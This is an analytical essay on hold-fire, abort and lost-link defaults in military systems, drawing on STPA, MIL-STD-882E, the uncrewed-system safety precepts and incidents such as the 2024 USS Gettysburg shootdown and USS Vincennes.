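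System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), avoids the problem by starting from losses rather than mishaps. Analysts first list the losses that the people concerned refuse to accept, which can include a failed mission as well as a death or a crash. For the drone, the list might include killing friendly troops or civilians, leaving the patrol undefended, and letting the enemy capture the drone.

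The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what. Here the operator commands the drone, its computer commands the weapon, and reports come back the other way. For each command, they ask whether a loss could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or not long enough. The computer's command to hold fire after a lost link produces answers such as these:

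- The computer holds fire while attackers are closing in, and the patrol is left undefended.
- It does not hold fire, and the weapon hits friendly soldiers who have entered the target area.
- It holds fire a few seconds too late, after the weapon has gone.
- It keeps holding fire after the link returns, and blocks a shot that the operator wants.

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen and write requirements to prevent it. The first two answers conflict, so the engineers discover early that "hold fire after a lost link" cannot be the whole requirement. They may need to distinguish a drone in transit from one protecting troops, or let the operator choose before the mission. STPA does not determine which loss matters more and normally assigns no probabilities, so somebody still has to compare the expected losses.

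US programmes that want to use STPA can now cite a standard for it, SAE International's J3307. The standard sets out the terms, steps and expected results of an STPA, and a company may use it to meet contractual or regulatory demands for a risk assessment (Vernacchia, *Learnings from Creation of J3307*, 2025). According to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2025), the standard's uses include defence contracts that mandate STPA and safety reviews by government programme offices. A programme could therefore run STPA alongside MIL-STD-882E, but it would still have to decide who accepts the risk of a mission loss, because MIL-STD-882E assigns that responsibility only for mishaps.

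### Rules for machines with nobody aboard

The 2021 guide adds precepts to the parent standard. Operational precepts (OSPs) are for the people who use an uncrewed system, and design precepts (DSPs) are for its engineers. A programme can depart from the precepts, but the US Department of Defense wants it to record the reasons and have the appropriate authority review any added risk.

OSP-2 tells people to consider the system unsafe until they can verify a safe state. This covers its movement, its weapons, anything it has picked up, and any exposure to chemical, biological or radiological hazards. It also applies to a machine that has been out of sight or contact, so a recovery crew should treat a drone returning from a lost link as armed until a report or a visual check shows otherwise. This rule is sound for approaching a machine but less helpful to an operator who has lost contact with a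 drone in combat and cannot check it.

OSP-7, the precept on alternative recovery points, covers missions that take the vehicle too far to return safely. The choice of recovery point depends on the remaining fuel or energy. Some are landing sites, and others are zones where the vehicle can destroy itself or its munitions can be made permanently inert. The Department wants to limit deaths, property damage and unexploded ordnance, and to keep equipment out of enemy hands. These aims can conflict, since a remote spot that endangers nobody may also be where the enemy can most easily collect the wreckage.

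OSP-10 lets the operator abort "if appropriate and feasible". It calls for an override that is separate from the artificial-intelligence software, so that a fault in the software cannot block it. The override may also need its own command pathway. DSP-8 calls for designers to provide an abort to a safe state. It does not limit this to cases where an abort is appropriate and feasible, but the Department's explanation of it adds "if possible". Its examples show how much an abort can vary. One stops a weapon from firing at a friendly target. Another sends a drone, which must keep flying to be safe, to a different waypoint because an aircraft has entered its flight pattern.

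An operator cannot send an abort command over a link that has failed. DSP-11 therefore calls for a preconfigured safe state and mode that the system adopts by itself after a safety-significant failure. The designers define part of this response, and the operator can define the rest when entering the mission. The Department expects the choice to reflect the mission and the threat. It also expects the system to distinguish between expected and unexpected losses of communications, so that a planned period of radio silence does not trigger an emergency response.

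A preset safe state can go wrong, as it did on one crewless boat. When its steering cable snapped, the boat detected the failure and went into its safe state, then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The Department suggests that a remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative.

The boat did what DSP-11 calls for: it detected a serious failure and entered a predetermined condition. Spinning may well have been safer than running straight ahead with no steering. But a spinning boat would be difficult to board, and it could endanger swimmers or other vessels if it drifted towards a harbour. Once its fuel ran out, it could only drift. Near an enemy, it would be easy to hit or capture. The crew could have stopped it sooner with the shut-off switch, but only while the radio worked, and the boat would still have drifted. The designers needed to consider what would happen after the boat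 entered its safe state and who would recover it.

DSP-12 calls for safe recovery only "if recovery is intended". For a vehicle that is meant to come back, this includes recovery when it is damaged or still carrying weapons that may be armed. The Department gives the example of a drone that fails to release a weapon and brings it home. The design should let the crew make both the weapon and its rack safe. DSP-12 has no such requirement for a one-way weapon, which is reasonable when the weapon hits its target. It also gives no guidance for a one-way weapon that loses its link or whose target disappears, so designers have to rely on the precepts about aborting and preconfigured states.

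Much of this responds to a weakness in the guide's 2007 edition. *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2016) presented a review by the US military services that listed "fail safe autonomy" among six critical gaps. The old precepts gave too little guidance on how an autonomous system should detect that something was wrong and respond safely, which a human operator does routinely. The reviewers wanted guidance on corrupted data, successful hacking, software that takes over functions reserved for people, and what the system should do if its first response fails to fix the problem.

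For that last question, Demmick pointed to the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. Both had descended, for different reasons, to avoid each other. A response that looks safe for one machine can be fatal in combination with another's. Several drones that lose their links at the same time and head for the same recovery point could also collide.

The 2021 edition fills part of the gap. Its precepts call for systems that detect serious failures and tampering. The edition also calls for designers to match the amount of autonomy to the available means of failing safely. It recommends redundant preconfigured responses in case one fails, but gives no general method for showing that the second will work when the first has not.

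### The revision of MIL-STD-882E

The Department has been reconsidering the parent standard since 2021, when it set up a joint working group to revise or replace it. US law requires federal agencies to use standards from outside government where this is lawful and practical, so the group first looked for a substitute. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, the SAE standard GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to accept the risks before people were exposed to them.

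Meanwhile, a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm led to a smaller amendment, Change 1, which the Department issued on 27 September 2023. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to make the weapon safe, a preplanned abort after launch, and an adjustable explosive yield. The additions Hales lists are more general. They define civilian harm and add its mitigation to the examples of requirements a programme should identify.

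The new definition covers civilian casualties from military operations and does not require them to be unintentional. The standard therefore covers some harm that a commander foresees and accepts, although it is unclear whether such harm counts as a mishap. Change 1 gives programmes a stronger reason to consider calling off a weapon in flight. Hales lists no similar addition for friendly troops who die because a weapon held fire.

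The larger revision would be MIL-STD-882F. DeLuca and Vega, in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024), reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the current standard and ranked them by priority. They did not list the gaps, so it is unclear whether mission loss is among them. If the working group recommended keeping the standard and the Defense Standardization Council agreed, the Air Force would draft 882F in stages, possibly followed by 882G. The Department was still planning to ask outside standards bodies whether they could provide an alternative. In mid-2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1 as the active and most current version.

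## Holding fire in air and missile defence

A commander can give an air-defence crew several orders to stop shooting, and most of them let a missile already in flight continue to its target. A requirement that a battery "hold fire" after a fault is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which order applies.

### Permissions and orders

US doctrine distinguishes weapons control statuses, which are standing permissions, from fire control orders, which interrupt what a crew is doing.

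| Term | What the crew may do | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free (status) | Fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly | No effect |
| Weapons tight (status) | Fire only at what it has positively identified as hostile | No effect |
| Weapons hold (status) | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | No effect |
| Cease engagement (order) | Stop the firing sequence against one target, perhaps to take on a more urgent one | Continue to the target |
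| Cease fire (order) | Stop firing or don't start, but keep tracking | Continue to the target |
| Hold fire (emergency order) | Stop firing | The crew destroys or diverts them if it can |

A crew may fire on an unidentified track under weapons free but not under weapons tight. When identification equipment fails, friendly aircraft become unidentified tracks. This endangers the aircraft under weapons free and mostly endangers people on the ground under weapons tight. Commanders can set separate statuses for aircraft and missiles, but this protects a friendly aircraft only while the crew recognises it as an aircraft.

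Weapons hold is the strictest standing permission, but it still allows firing in self-defence. A crew that sincerely believes a missile is coming at its ship may fire. Weapons hold therefore gives little protection against mistaking a friend for an attacker, one of the most common causes of friendly fire.

A "cease fire" order does not stop a missile already in flight, though it sounds like the most complete of the orders. Commanders use it to keep two units from firing missiles at the same target, so the first missile has to continue. If a missile is heading for a friendly aircraft, the right order is "hold fire".

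All three orders need a working radio. A battery that loses all contact with its headquarters goes into what US doctrine calls autonomous operation. The battery's commander then takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets. The battery normally works from the last orders it received and from procedural control, meaning routes, altitudes and times agreed beforehand for friendly aircraft.

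A battery that loses contact with headquarters may still fire, because otherwise an enemy could disarm every battery by jamming its radio. But agreed routes go out of date. A damaged jet coming home early by the shortest path may be outside its corridor, and the headquarters that knows about it cannot call the battery. A commander can reduce this danger by ordering in advance that isolated batteries go to weapons tight. That makes sense where many friendly aircraft are flying, but is much harder to justify for a battery whose main job is stopping missiles.

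### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The Navy released its investigation a year later, with heavy redactions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake.

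The strike group had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official as saying that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air.

Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence but had sailed with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its officers had no part in planning the strikes. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of the team in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights, did not understand when the jets would leave or return.

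The equipment that might have made up for this was unreliable. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had failed for about three hours earlier that night. The ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded challenge to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply, had been failing intermittently for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the IFF equipment wasn't working.

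Several things then went wrong close together. The watch changed. The cruiser's helicopter came in to land, so the crew reduced the coverage of the main radar until shortly before the shots. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems. Observers on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. When two more tracks appeared, the screens showed them as "unknown" and the team took them for cruise missiles.

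It mattered that the team didn't know whether the IFF was working, because a missing reply is strong evidence of a missile only if the equipment works. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten tracks approaching the carrier is a missile, that missiles never reply, and that the ship receives replies from 99% of friendly aircraft. A track that doesn't reply then has a probability of about 92% of being a missile. If faults lose half of the friendly replies, that probability falls to about 18%, although the track looks the same on the screen.

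Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings, relying partly on unnamed sources. He wrote that ships in that situation must kill anything not positively identified as friendly, which amounts to weapons free. He also described an interlock in which the missile system challenges each target before launch and will not fire at one that returns a valid coded reply.

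This interlock is a form of holding fire by default, but unlike a railway signal it does not fail safe, because the cruiser is free to shoot if a reply is lost. The designers had a good reason for this, since an enemy missile will never send a friendly reply and a ship that held fire until it received one would be defenceless. However, a fault in the identification equipment leaves friendly aircraft unprotected, and nothing on the screen shows that this has happened.

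### Almost five minutes

In Air Force Times's timeline, which uses Zulu (Greenwich) time, Gettysburg launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the staff had believed there was an anti-ship missile. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch for the strike group's commander, did not order anyone to break engage (end the engagement), hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes.

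The way the group delegated authority made the delay worse. Under "command by negation", a subordinate such as Gettysburg's captain acts on his own judgement unless a superior overrules him. This lets ships respond quickly, but silence from the carrier then counts as consent. According to The War Zone, calls to cease fire did go out, but people on the cruiser ignored them or didn't hear them.

It may have been too late to save the first jet by the time anyone on the carrier understood what was happening, but there was still time to save the second. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Most of the five minutes came after both launches, when the missing order mattered mainly to a third Super Hornet, which Gettysburg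 had targeted but did not fire at, and to any other friendly aircraft still in the air.

Sources disagree about whether anyone stopped the second missile. Shortly after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact". The fuller accounts of the investigation describe a miss. The jet's crew used their afterburners to get away and nearly ejected as the missile followed them. They saw its motor burn out, felt the aircraft shake as it passed one or two plane-lengths behind, and watched it explode in the water. The Aviationist puts the gap at about 100 feet, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command calls it a near miss.

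The missile therefore probably missed, although a missile that the ship had disabled could look much the same from the cockpit, and the redactions may conceal an order. The incident shouldn't count as evidence that a hold-fire order saved the second jet.

If the staff had ordered "cease fire" while that missile was in flight, doctrine would have allowed it to continue, so only an order to stop the missile itself could have helped.

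### What other defaults would have cost

Different defaults might have prevented the shootdown at several points, but each would have weakened the defence if the tracks had been missiles. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers 15 km in a minute.

| Moment | Default that might have helped | Cost against real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| The IFF and Link 16 become unreliable | Go to weapons tight and warn every new watch | The crew must find positive evidence of an attack, perhaps with only a minute or two to spare |
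| Radar coverage returns after the helicopter lands | Treat new tracks as unidentified until the carrier confirms which aircraft are still flying | A 20-second check lets a missile come 5 km closer |
| The captain is about to fire near the carrier's landing route | Require the strike group's agreement | The ship cannot fire there if the radio fails |
| "Stop shooting at us" comes over the radio | Hold fire against every track until somebody has checked it again | The crew loses interceptors already in flight, and an attack may get through |

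The check with the carrier seems to offer the best trade-off. It would have addressed the false belief that every friendly aircraft had landed, and a crew could skip it when a missile was too close. Weapons tight would have helped less than it seems, because the team had already decided that the tracks were hostile. It would have worked only if "positively identified" had required more evidence than a missing reply and an approach towards the carrier, since a friendly jet coming in to land also approaches the carrier.

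Requiring the strike group's agreement would have brought in people with better information, but an enemy could then jam the radio and attack along the landing route.

A hold-fire order after the radio call would have been justified, because a warning from one's own pilots is strong evidence. But a cruise missile at that speed covers 75 km in five minutes, which is farther than a ship's own radar can usually detect one flying just above the waves. A blanket hold of that length could therefore last through an entire attack, from detection to impact. A brief hold on only the doubtful tracks, with the crew still free to engage others, would have been much less risky.

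Operators can also mistake a hostile target for a friendly one. In June 2017, a US ship launched an interceptor at a ballistic-missile target in a test. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* reports that a sailor wrongly marked the target as friendly, which triggered the interceptor's self-destruct sequence. The system responded as it should to a friendly target, but in a war the same error would have let a ballistic missile through.

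The Gettysburg investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had both the information and the time to prevent the shot, and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from poor equipment and limited proficiency. He could have acted on that risk days earlier, when tightening the rules or repairing the equipment would have been much less dangerous than with missiles in the air.

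### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf region during the Iran–Iraq war show the two errors more clearly. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The United States was not at war with Iraq, whose aircraft regularly flew over the Gulf to attack shipping. The crew tracked the jet and radioed it, but did not fire at it or its missiles. The attack killed 37 sailors. Iraq said it was a mistake.

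On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. About seven minutes later, Vincennes shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 descending to attack, but the ship's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code.

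The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect an attack. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute lists the movement of Iranian F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an F-14 that another cruiser had warned away the day before, and a specific warning of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend. But the briefing for arriving ships had also described a complex and orderly pattern of commercial flights. Both the Stark crew, who expected the aircraft they saw to be harmless, and the Vincennes crew, who expected theirs to be hostile, gave too little weight to contrary evidence.

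| | USS Stark, 1987 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What approached | An Iraqi jet, then two missiles | An Iranian airliner |
| What the crew believed | The jet was not a threat | The airliner was an attacking F-14 |
| What the crew did | Held fire | Fired |
| Deaths | 37 | 290 |

Holding fire by default would have saved the airliner but would not have helped Stark. Firing at any aircraft that came close might have saved Stark, but it would also have endangered the Gulf's airliners every day. The death tolls don't show which default is better, because they leave out the occasions when a ship was right to fire or to hold fire, which few people write about.

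Stark's crew also had an option between shooting the jet and doing nothing. They could have switched on the ship's Phalanx gun, which they had left in standby. That would have made it less dangerous to keep holding fire against an aircraft of uncertain intent, because the gun might have stopped a missile.

### What makes holding fire safer

A second layer of defence makes it safer for a crew to hold fire, as a ready Phalanx might have done for Stark. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) calls for a "mix" of weapons and sensors, so that one system covers another's limitations. For example, an aircraft that flies low to avoid a Patriot battery may come within reach of a short-range Avenger. The manual also treats warning, dispersal and protective construction as a commander's first line of defence. These measures also make holding fire safer, because fewer people die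 if an attack gets through.

The extra layer takes weapons from other areas, where commanders may have to accept more risk. The inner layer also has less time to tell friend from enemy. If the outer battery passes every doubtful track inwards, the crew of the last gun will have to make the same decision in a few seconds.

Extra time to check a target helps only if the crew gets new information while it waits. On Vincennes, another look at the height readings would have shown that the supposed attacker was climbing. Gettysburg's crew would have learned almost nothing from watching the same faulty IFF display for twenty seconds. A radar aircraft that sees over the horizon can provide both time and new information, because it can find a missile earlier and follow friendly aircraft all the way home.

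A second source of identification has to be independent of the first. If three sources each miss one friendly aircraft in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same aircraft only once in a thousand. But if all three send their reports through a program that loses everything one time in fifty, they fail together at least one time in fifty. Eyer's account in Station HYPO describes something close to this on Gettysburg, where IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare reports could all get stuck in the same part of the ship's combat system. He adds that a separate network that might have identified the jet was out of action. The Navy has not confirmed every detail, but officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected other ships and that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system.

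People can also provide independent identification. Eyer wrote that one operator on Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that somebody on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that it was friendly. If he is right, the ship needed a rule that any credible report that an aircraft is friendly stops the launch until the captain has dealt with the report.

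Better identification and a second layer of defence work best together. In the earlier example, the chance of a missile is 18%. If shooting down a friendly jet would kill the two people aboard, and a missile that got through would kill 37, as on Stark, the expected-loss threshold for firing is about 5%. The crew should therefore fire even after learning that its IFF is faulty. If another layer would stop four missiles out of five, the threshold rises to about 21%, and with the same evidence the crew should hold fire.

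## Calling off a weapon after launch

Under a hold-fire order, the crew must destroy or divert missiles already in flight if they can, but often they can't. Calling off a weapon after launch requires a way to send it an order, enough time and energy for it to respond, and somewhere emptier than the target for it to come down.

### The last useful moment

Somebody has to recognise that the attack has gone wrong, decide to stop it and transmit the order, and the weapon then has to respond. For a weapon flying at speed $v$, the problem must arise while the weapon is still at least this far from the target:

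$$d = v\,(t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{respond}})$$

If a missile flies at 250 m/s and the four steps take 5, 4, 1 and 4 seconds, they take 14 seconds in total and must start while the missile is at least 3.5 km from the target. If a bus pulls up beside the target when the missile is 3 km away, it is too late to help the passengers, even though impact is still 12 seconds away.

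People account for nine of the 14 seconds. Eliminating the radio delay would gain only 250 metres, while halving the time people take to recognise and decide would gain more than a kilometre. The weapon's speed matters just as much. At 50 m/s, it would travel only 700 metres in the same 14 seconds.

These distances are a large part of a typical bomb's flight. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a since-replaced edition of US doctrine on air attacks near friendly troops, aircraft at medium altitude may release weapons more than four nautical miles (7.4 km) from the target. At 250 m/s, a bomb takes about 30 seconds to cover that distance, and an abort would help only with problems that arise in the first 16 seconds. In one of the doctrine's sample radio exchanges, a pilot reports a bomb released with 27 seconds to impact, which would shorten that window to 13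 seconds.

Someone has to watch the target to recognise a problem. In close air support this is mainly the job of the joint terminal attack controller, who directs the aircraft, usually from the ground. The controller watches for civilians entering the area and for movement of the target. To speed up the decision, once a pilot announces the attack run, everyone else stays off the radio until the controller clears or aborts the attack. Anyone who thinks an abort is necessary can still call one without asking permission.

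An abort call may need a code, presumably so that an enemy cannot break up attacks by imitating the controller. When the aircrew arrives, it gives the controller a challenge, and the controller looks up the correct reply and keeps it secret. To abort, the controller says "abort" with that reply, which adds almost no delay because the controller already has it. If the aircrew and controller haven't agreed on a code, the controller says "abort" three times.

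These calls work best before release, when the pilot can keep the bomb on the aircraft. With several aircraft, the controller can create more opportunities to stop by spacing out the attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest intervals of about a minute for laser-guided bombs dropped from medium altitude, and more than two minutes if the controller wants to see the effect of one precision weapon before deciding on the next. If all the aircraft attack together, the controller cannot correct or abort between impacts. Spacing out the attacks, however, puts the pilots at greater risk because the enemy has more time to escape or shoot back.

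### Stopping, waving off and steering away

The options after release depend on the kind of weapon, and none of them makes the weapon disappear.

| Action | What it needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate or destroy a missile | A working command link, time to respond, and empty ground or sea below | A falling missile or fragments, perhaps with live explosive |
| Wave off a loitering munition | A working link, and enough height and energy to climb away | An armed munition that still needs somewhere to go |
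| Steer a guided bomb to an empty area | A way to change its aim point, enough energy to get there, and an area that somebody has checked | An explosion or an unexploded bomb in that area |

Deactivating a missile usually means it stops homing or its warhead won't detonate. It keeps its speed, so it can still kill somebody when it lands. Destroying it breaks it into smaller pieces but scatters them over a wider area. Falling debris hardly matters over open sea, so destroying the missile is a much more attractive option for a ship than for a battery defending a city. Debris is also less of a danger at test ranges, which clear people from the area where pieces could fall.

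A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives. If the operator waves it off, it breaks off the dive and climbs, much as an airliner does when it abandons a landing. The operator gains time to look again and perhaps attack later, so a mistaken wave-off is a less serious error than destroying a missile by mistake. But each climb uses energy, and many of these weapons are not built to land. If no target turns up, the operator must still choose where the munition comes down. The operator loses this choice if an enemy jams the link during the dive.

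A laser-guided bomb homes on the light that a laser reflects from its target. Switching off the laser may not be a safe way to call the bomb off. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the weapon may lose its lock if the laser doesn't stay on for long enough, and its flight then becomes unpredictable. Clouds had a similar effect in the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons used there needed the laser throughout their flight, and one whose laser hit a cloud became a "dumb" bomb, according to a declassified US Air Force document released by GulfLINK (1996). Forecasters had been looking for cloud bases above 10,000 feet, but the crews needed a clear line from the release point to the target.

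Losing the laser therefore makes a precise weapon imprecise. To make the bomb land somewhere acceptable, the operator has to keep guiding it while moving the aim point. This kind of abort needs as much clear sky as the attack did, and the new aim point must be within the bomb's reach, which shrinks every second as it falls. A bomb that steers to fixed coordinates and has no receiver cannot be given a new aim point after release.

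The operator has no time to search for an empty area after release, so planners have to pick one beforehand. They can also reduce the harm from a bomb that nobody can steer by choosing the direction of attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff generally want aircraft to attack roughly parallel to the front line of friendly troops, so that bombs landing short or long fall along a line that does not cross those troops. A bomb that loses its guidance may well do the same.

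### When an abort makes things worse

An abort that comes too late may only move the impact to an unplanned place. Suppose three bystanders have walked up to a target and will die if the bomb hits it. A late abort would send the bomb into one of four neighbouring plots, each equally likely, and one of them contains a house with twelve people inside who would all die if the bomb hit that plot. The expected number of deaths is three either way. Aborting would lower it to two if the house held eight people, but raise it to five if the house held twenty.

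The operator can make this comparison only if they already know something about the surroundings, because there is no time to learn it in the last few seconds. Planners usually study the target more closely than the fields and streets around it. That is a reason to set the cut-off before launch and, once it has passed, to let the weapon continue unless the surroundings are known to be emptier than the target.

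Such a rule could be abused, because a crew that expects to be blamed for a failed attack has an incentive to decide that the cut-off has passed. The rule also makes less sense when the target turns out to be something like a hospital, where a bomb could easily kill more people than it would by falling at random nearby.

An early abort can also lead to deaths, because close air support often protects troops who are under attack. This risk is small if the aircraft can turn round and try again. In heavily defended airspace it may get only one pass, so calling off the bomb has much the same effect as a battery holding fire. Even so, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the controller to abort if the aircraft is not lined up with the correct target or if friendly troops appear to be in danger.

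### The legal duty to cancel

Article 57(2)(b) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

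Armies have always used weapons they cannot recall. Few lawyers would say that artillery shells are unlawful because nobody can stop them after firing. On the usual reading, Article 57 requires people to stop an attack only if they still can. The decision to launch therefore matters more when a weapon cannot be recalled, and the article also requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. If civilians may well wander into the area, a commander who has a recallable missile would find it hard to justify using one that cannot be recalled.

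A weakness of this reading is that an army could end up with fewer duties by buying weapons that send back less information. The duty begins when something "becomes apparent", and an attacker who fires a weapon without a camera at a place nobody is watching will learn very little after launch. The problem is minor for a shell that lands within a minute, but it is more serious for a weapon that searches for targets for half an hour, because circumstances may by then be quite different from those the commander considered at launch.

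Some people in the debate over autonomous weapons argue that people must be able to deactivate a weapon at any step of an attack. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, rejects this in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He gives the example of a dispenser that glides to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks its own vehicle and strikes within seconds. The attacker would need 40 operators to supervise every munition. Work also warns that a blanket requirement could lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, which might kill more civilians.

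The example of the 40 munitions shows that a universal requirement is impractical, but it favours Work's position. An operator who needs 14 seconds to abort could not stop a munition that strikes in five, even with a perfect link, but might well be able to stop the dispenser on its way, before it releases anything. Work accepts such checkpoints where they are "feasible and valuable", so he and his opponents disagree less than it first appears.

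The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which Work describes in his own history of the subject, is a better argument for a recall. It was a small flying munition that could travel up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought it was too likely to attack the wrong target, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. Work notes that a data link could have solved the problem, but would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

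A weapon can also end its own attack without a link. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Work quotes, called for systems to complete an engagement in the time that commanders and operators intended, or else terminate it or ask for human input. A time limit works under jamming, and it keeps the weapon from searching long after the commander's information has gone out of date. But it would not stop the attack if a bus arrived two minutes into a ten-minute search. The case for a recall is therefore strongest for weapons that fly or search for much longer than it takes people to abort them.

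US safety guidance for uncrewed systems has become more cautious about requiring that operators be able to abort a mission. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018) said that the operator "must have the ability to abort/terminate/kill the mission", while the 2021 guide adds the qualifier "if appropriate and feasible". The 2018 precepts also said that a system "shall" be able to abort but only that it "should" return to a safe state, so even this stricter wording allowed for an abort that did not end in a safe state.

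### Weapons that fail to leave or to explode

Sometimes a weapon stays on the aircraft after the crew gives the order to release it. This is called a hung store, and the crew has to choose between jettisoning the weapon and landing with it. Crews normally try to jettison a weapon unarmed, so that it should not explode on impact. They still need an empty area to drop it in, and the fault that held the weapon may also prevent the jettison. Somebody then has to find the jettisoned weapon, because the enemy or a child could find it first.

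Landing keeps the weapon under friendly control but takes it to a place full of people. The jolt of touchdown could shake it loose, and the crew may not know whether the failed release partly armed it. Jettison is usually the better choice over open water with a clear area below. Over a city, it is usually safer to carry the weapon to a runway by a route that avoids houses, provided the aircraft has enough fuel and can fly normally with the extra weight.

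A hung weapon is much less of a problem if no one has energised it yet. This is another reason for the precept, listed by Fornoff, that operators should energise weapons as late as possible.

Other weapons leave the aircraft normally but fail to explode when they hit the ground. An unexploded bomb may look like a successful abort because nobody died on impact, but its explosive can remain dangerous for decades, mostly to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask controllers to log unexploded ordnance along with the damage from each attack. However, smoke and dust can hide the result for several minutes, and controllers are allowed to report only what they can see, so the log will miss some duds.

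Programmes rarely have a public numerical limit on what a weapon may leave behind, but Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs down. With both features, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

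For 10,000 activated mines, the protocol therefore allows up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to ten to remain working after 120. If 1,000 remain, the backup feature has to deactivate 99% of them. Engineers can test against these limits because the protocol specifies the failure, the deadline and the permitted fraction, all of which are missing from a requirement such as "The missile shall be capable of being aborted".

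The limits describe how the mines work, which is only part of the danger. A deactivated mine still contains its explosive, and a person clearing the field cannot tell the 990 dead mines from the ten live ones by looking at them, so the clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live.

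## Returning, loitering or landing after a lost link

Unlike a missile or bomb, a reusable drone can return with its weapons still on board. Designers often make this the default response to a lost link, which is the loss of the radio connection between an uncrewed vehicle and its controller. The drone then flies unsupervised, sometimes for hours, on a plan written before the link failed.

### From silence to landing

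The drone's computer first has to detect that the link is down. This is difficult because the link carries commands up to the drone and pictures and readings down to the operator, and either half can fail alone. The computer can detect when commands stop arriving, but if only the downward half fails, everything may look normal on board while the operator sees nothing. A US Predator lost that half, called the return link, on 13 May 2009. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), the aircraft did not return to its base, and nobody had located a crash site.

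The computer then waits for a set time, because a hill or a steep turn can block the signal for a few seconds and a drone that went home at every interruption would achieve very little. But the drone flies unsupervised during the wait, and at 200 km/h it covers about 1.7 km in 30 seconds and nearly 17 km in five minutes.

When the timer runs out, the drone may climb or circle to regain the link. Climbing helps if terrain or the curve of the Earth is blocking the signal. Over flat ground, the horizon is about 80 km away at a height of 500 metres and about 160 km away at 2,000 metres. But climbing doesn't help if the radio is broken, and it may take the drone into the path of other aircraft or make the drone easier for an enemy to see.

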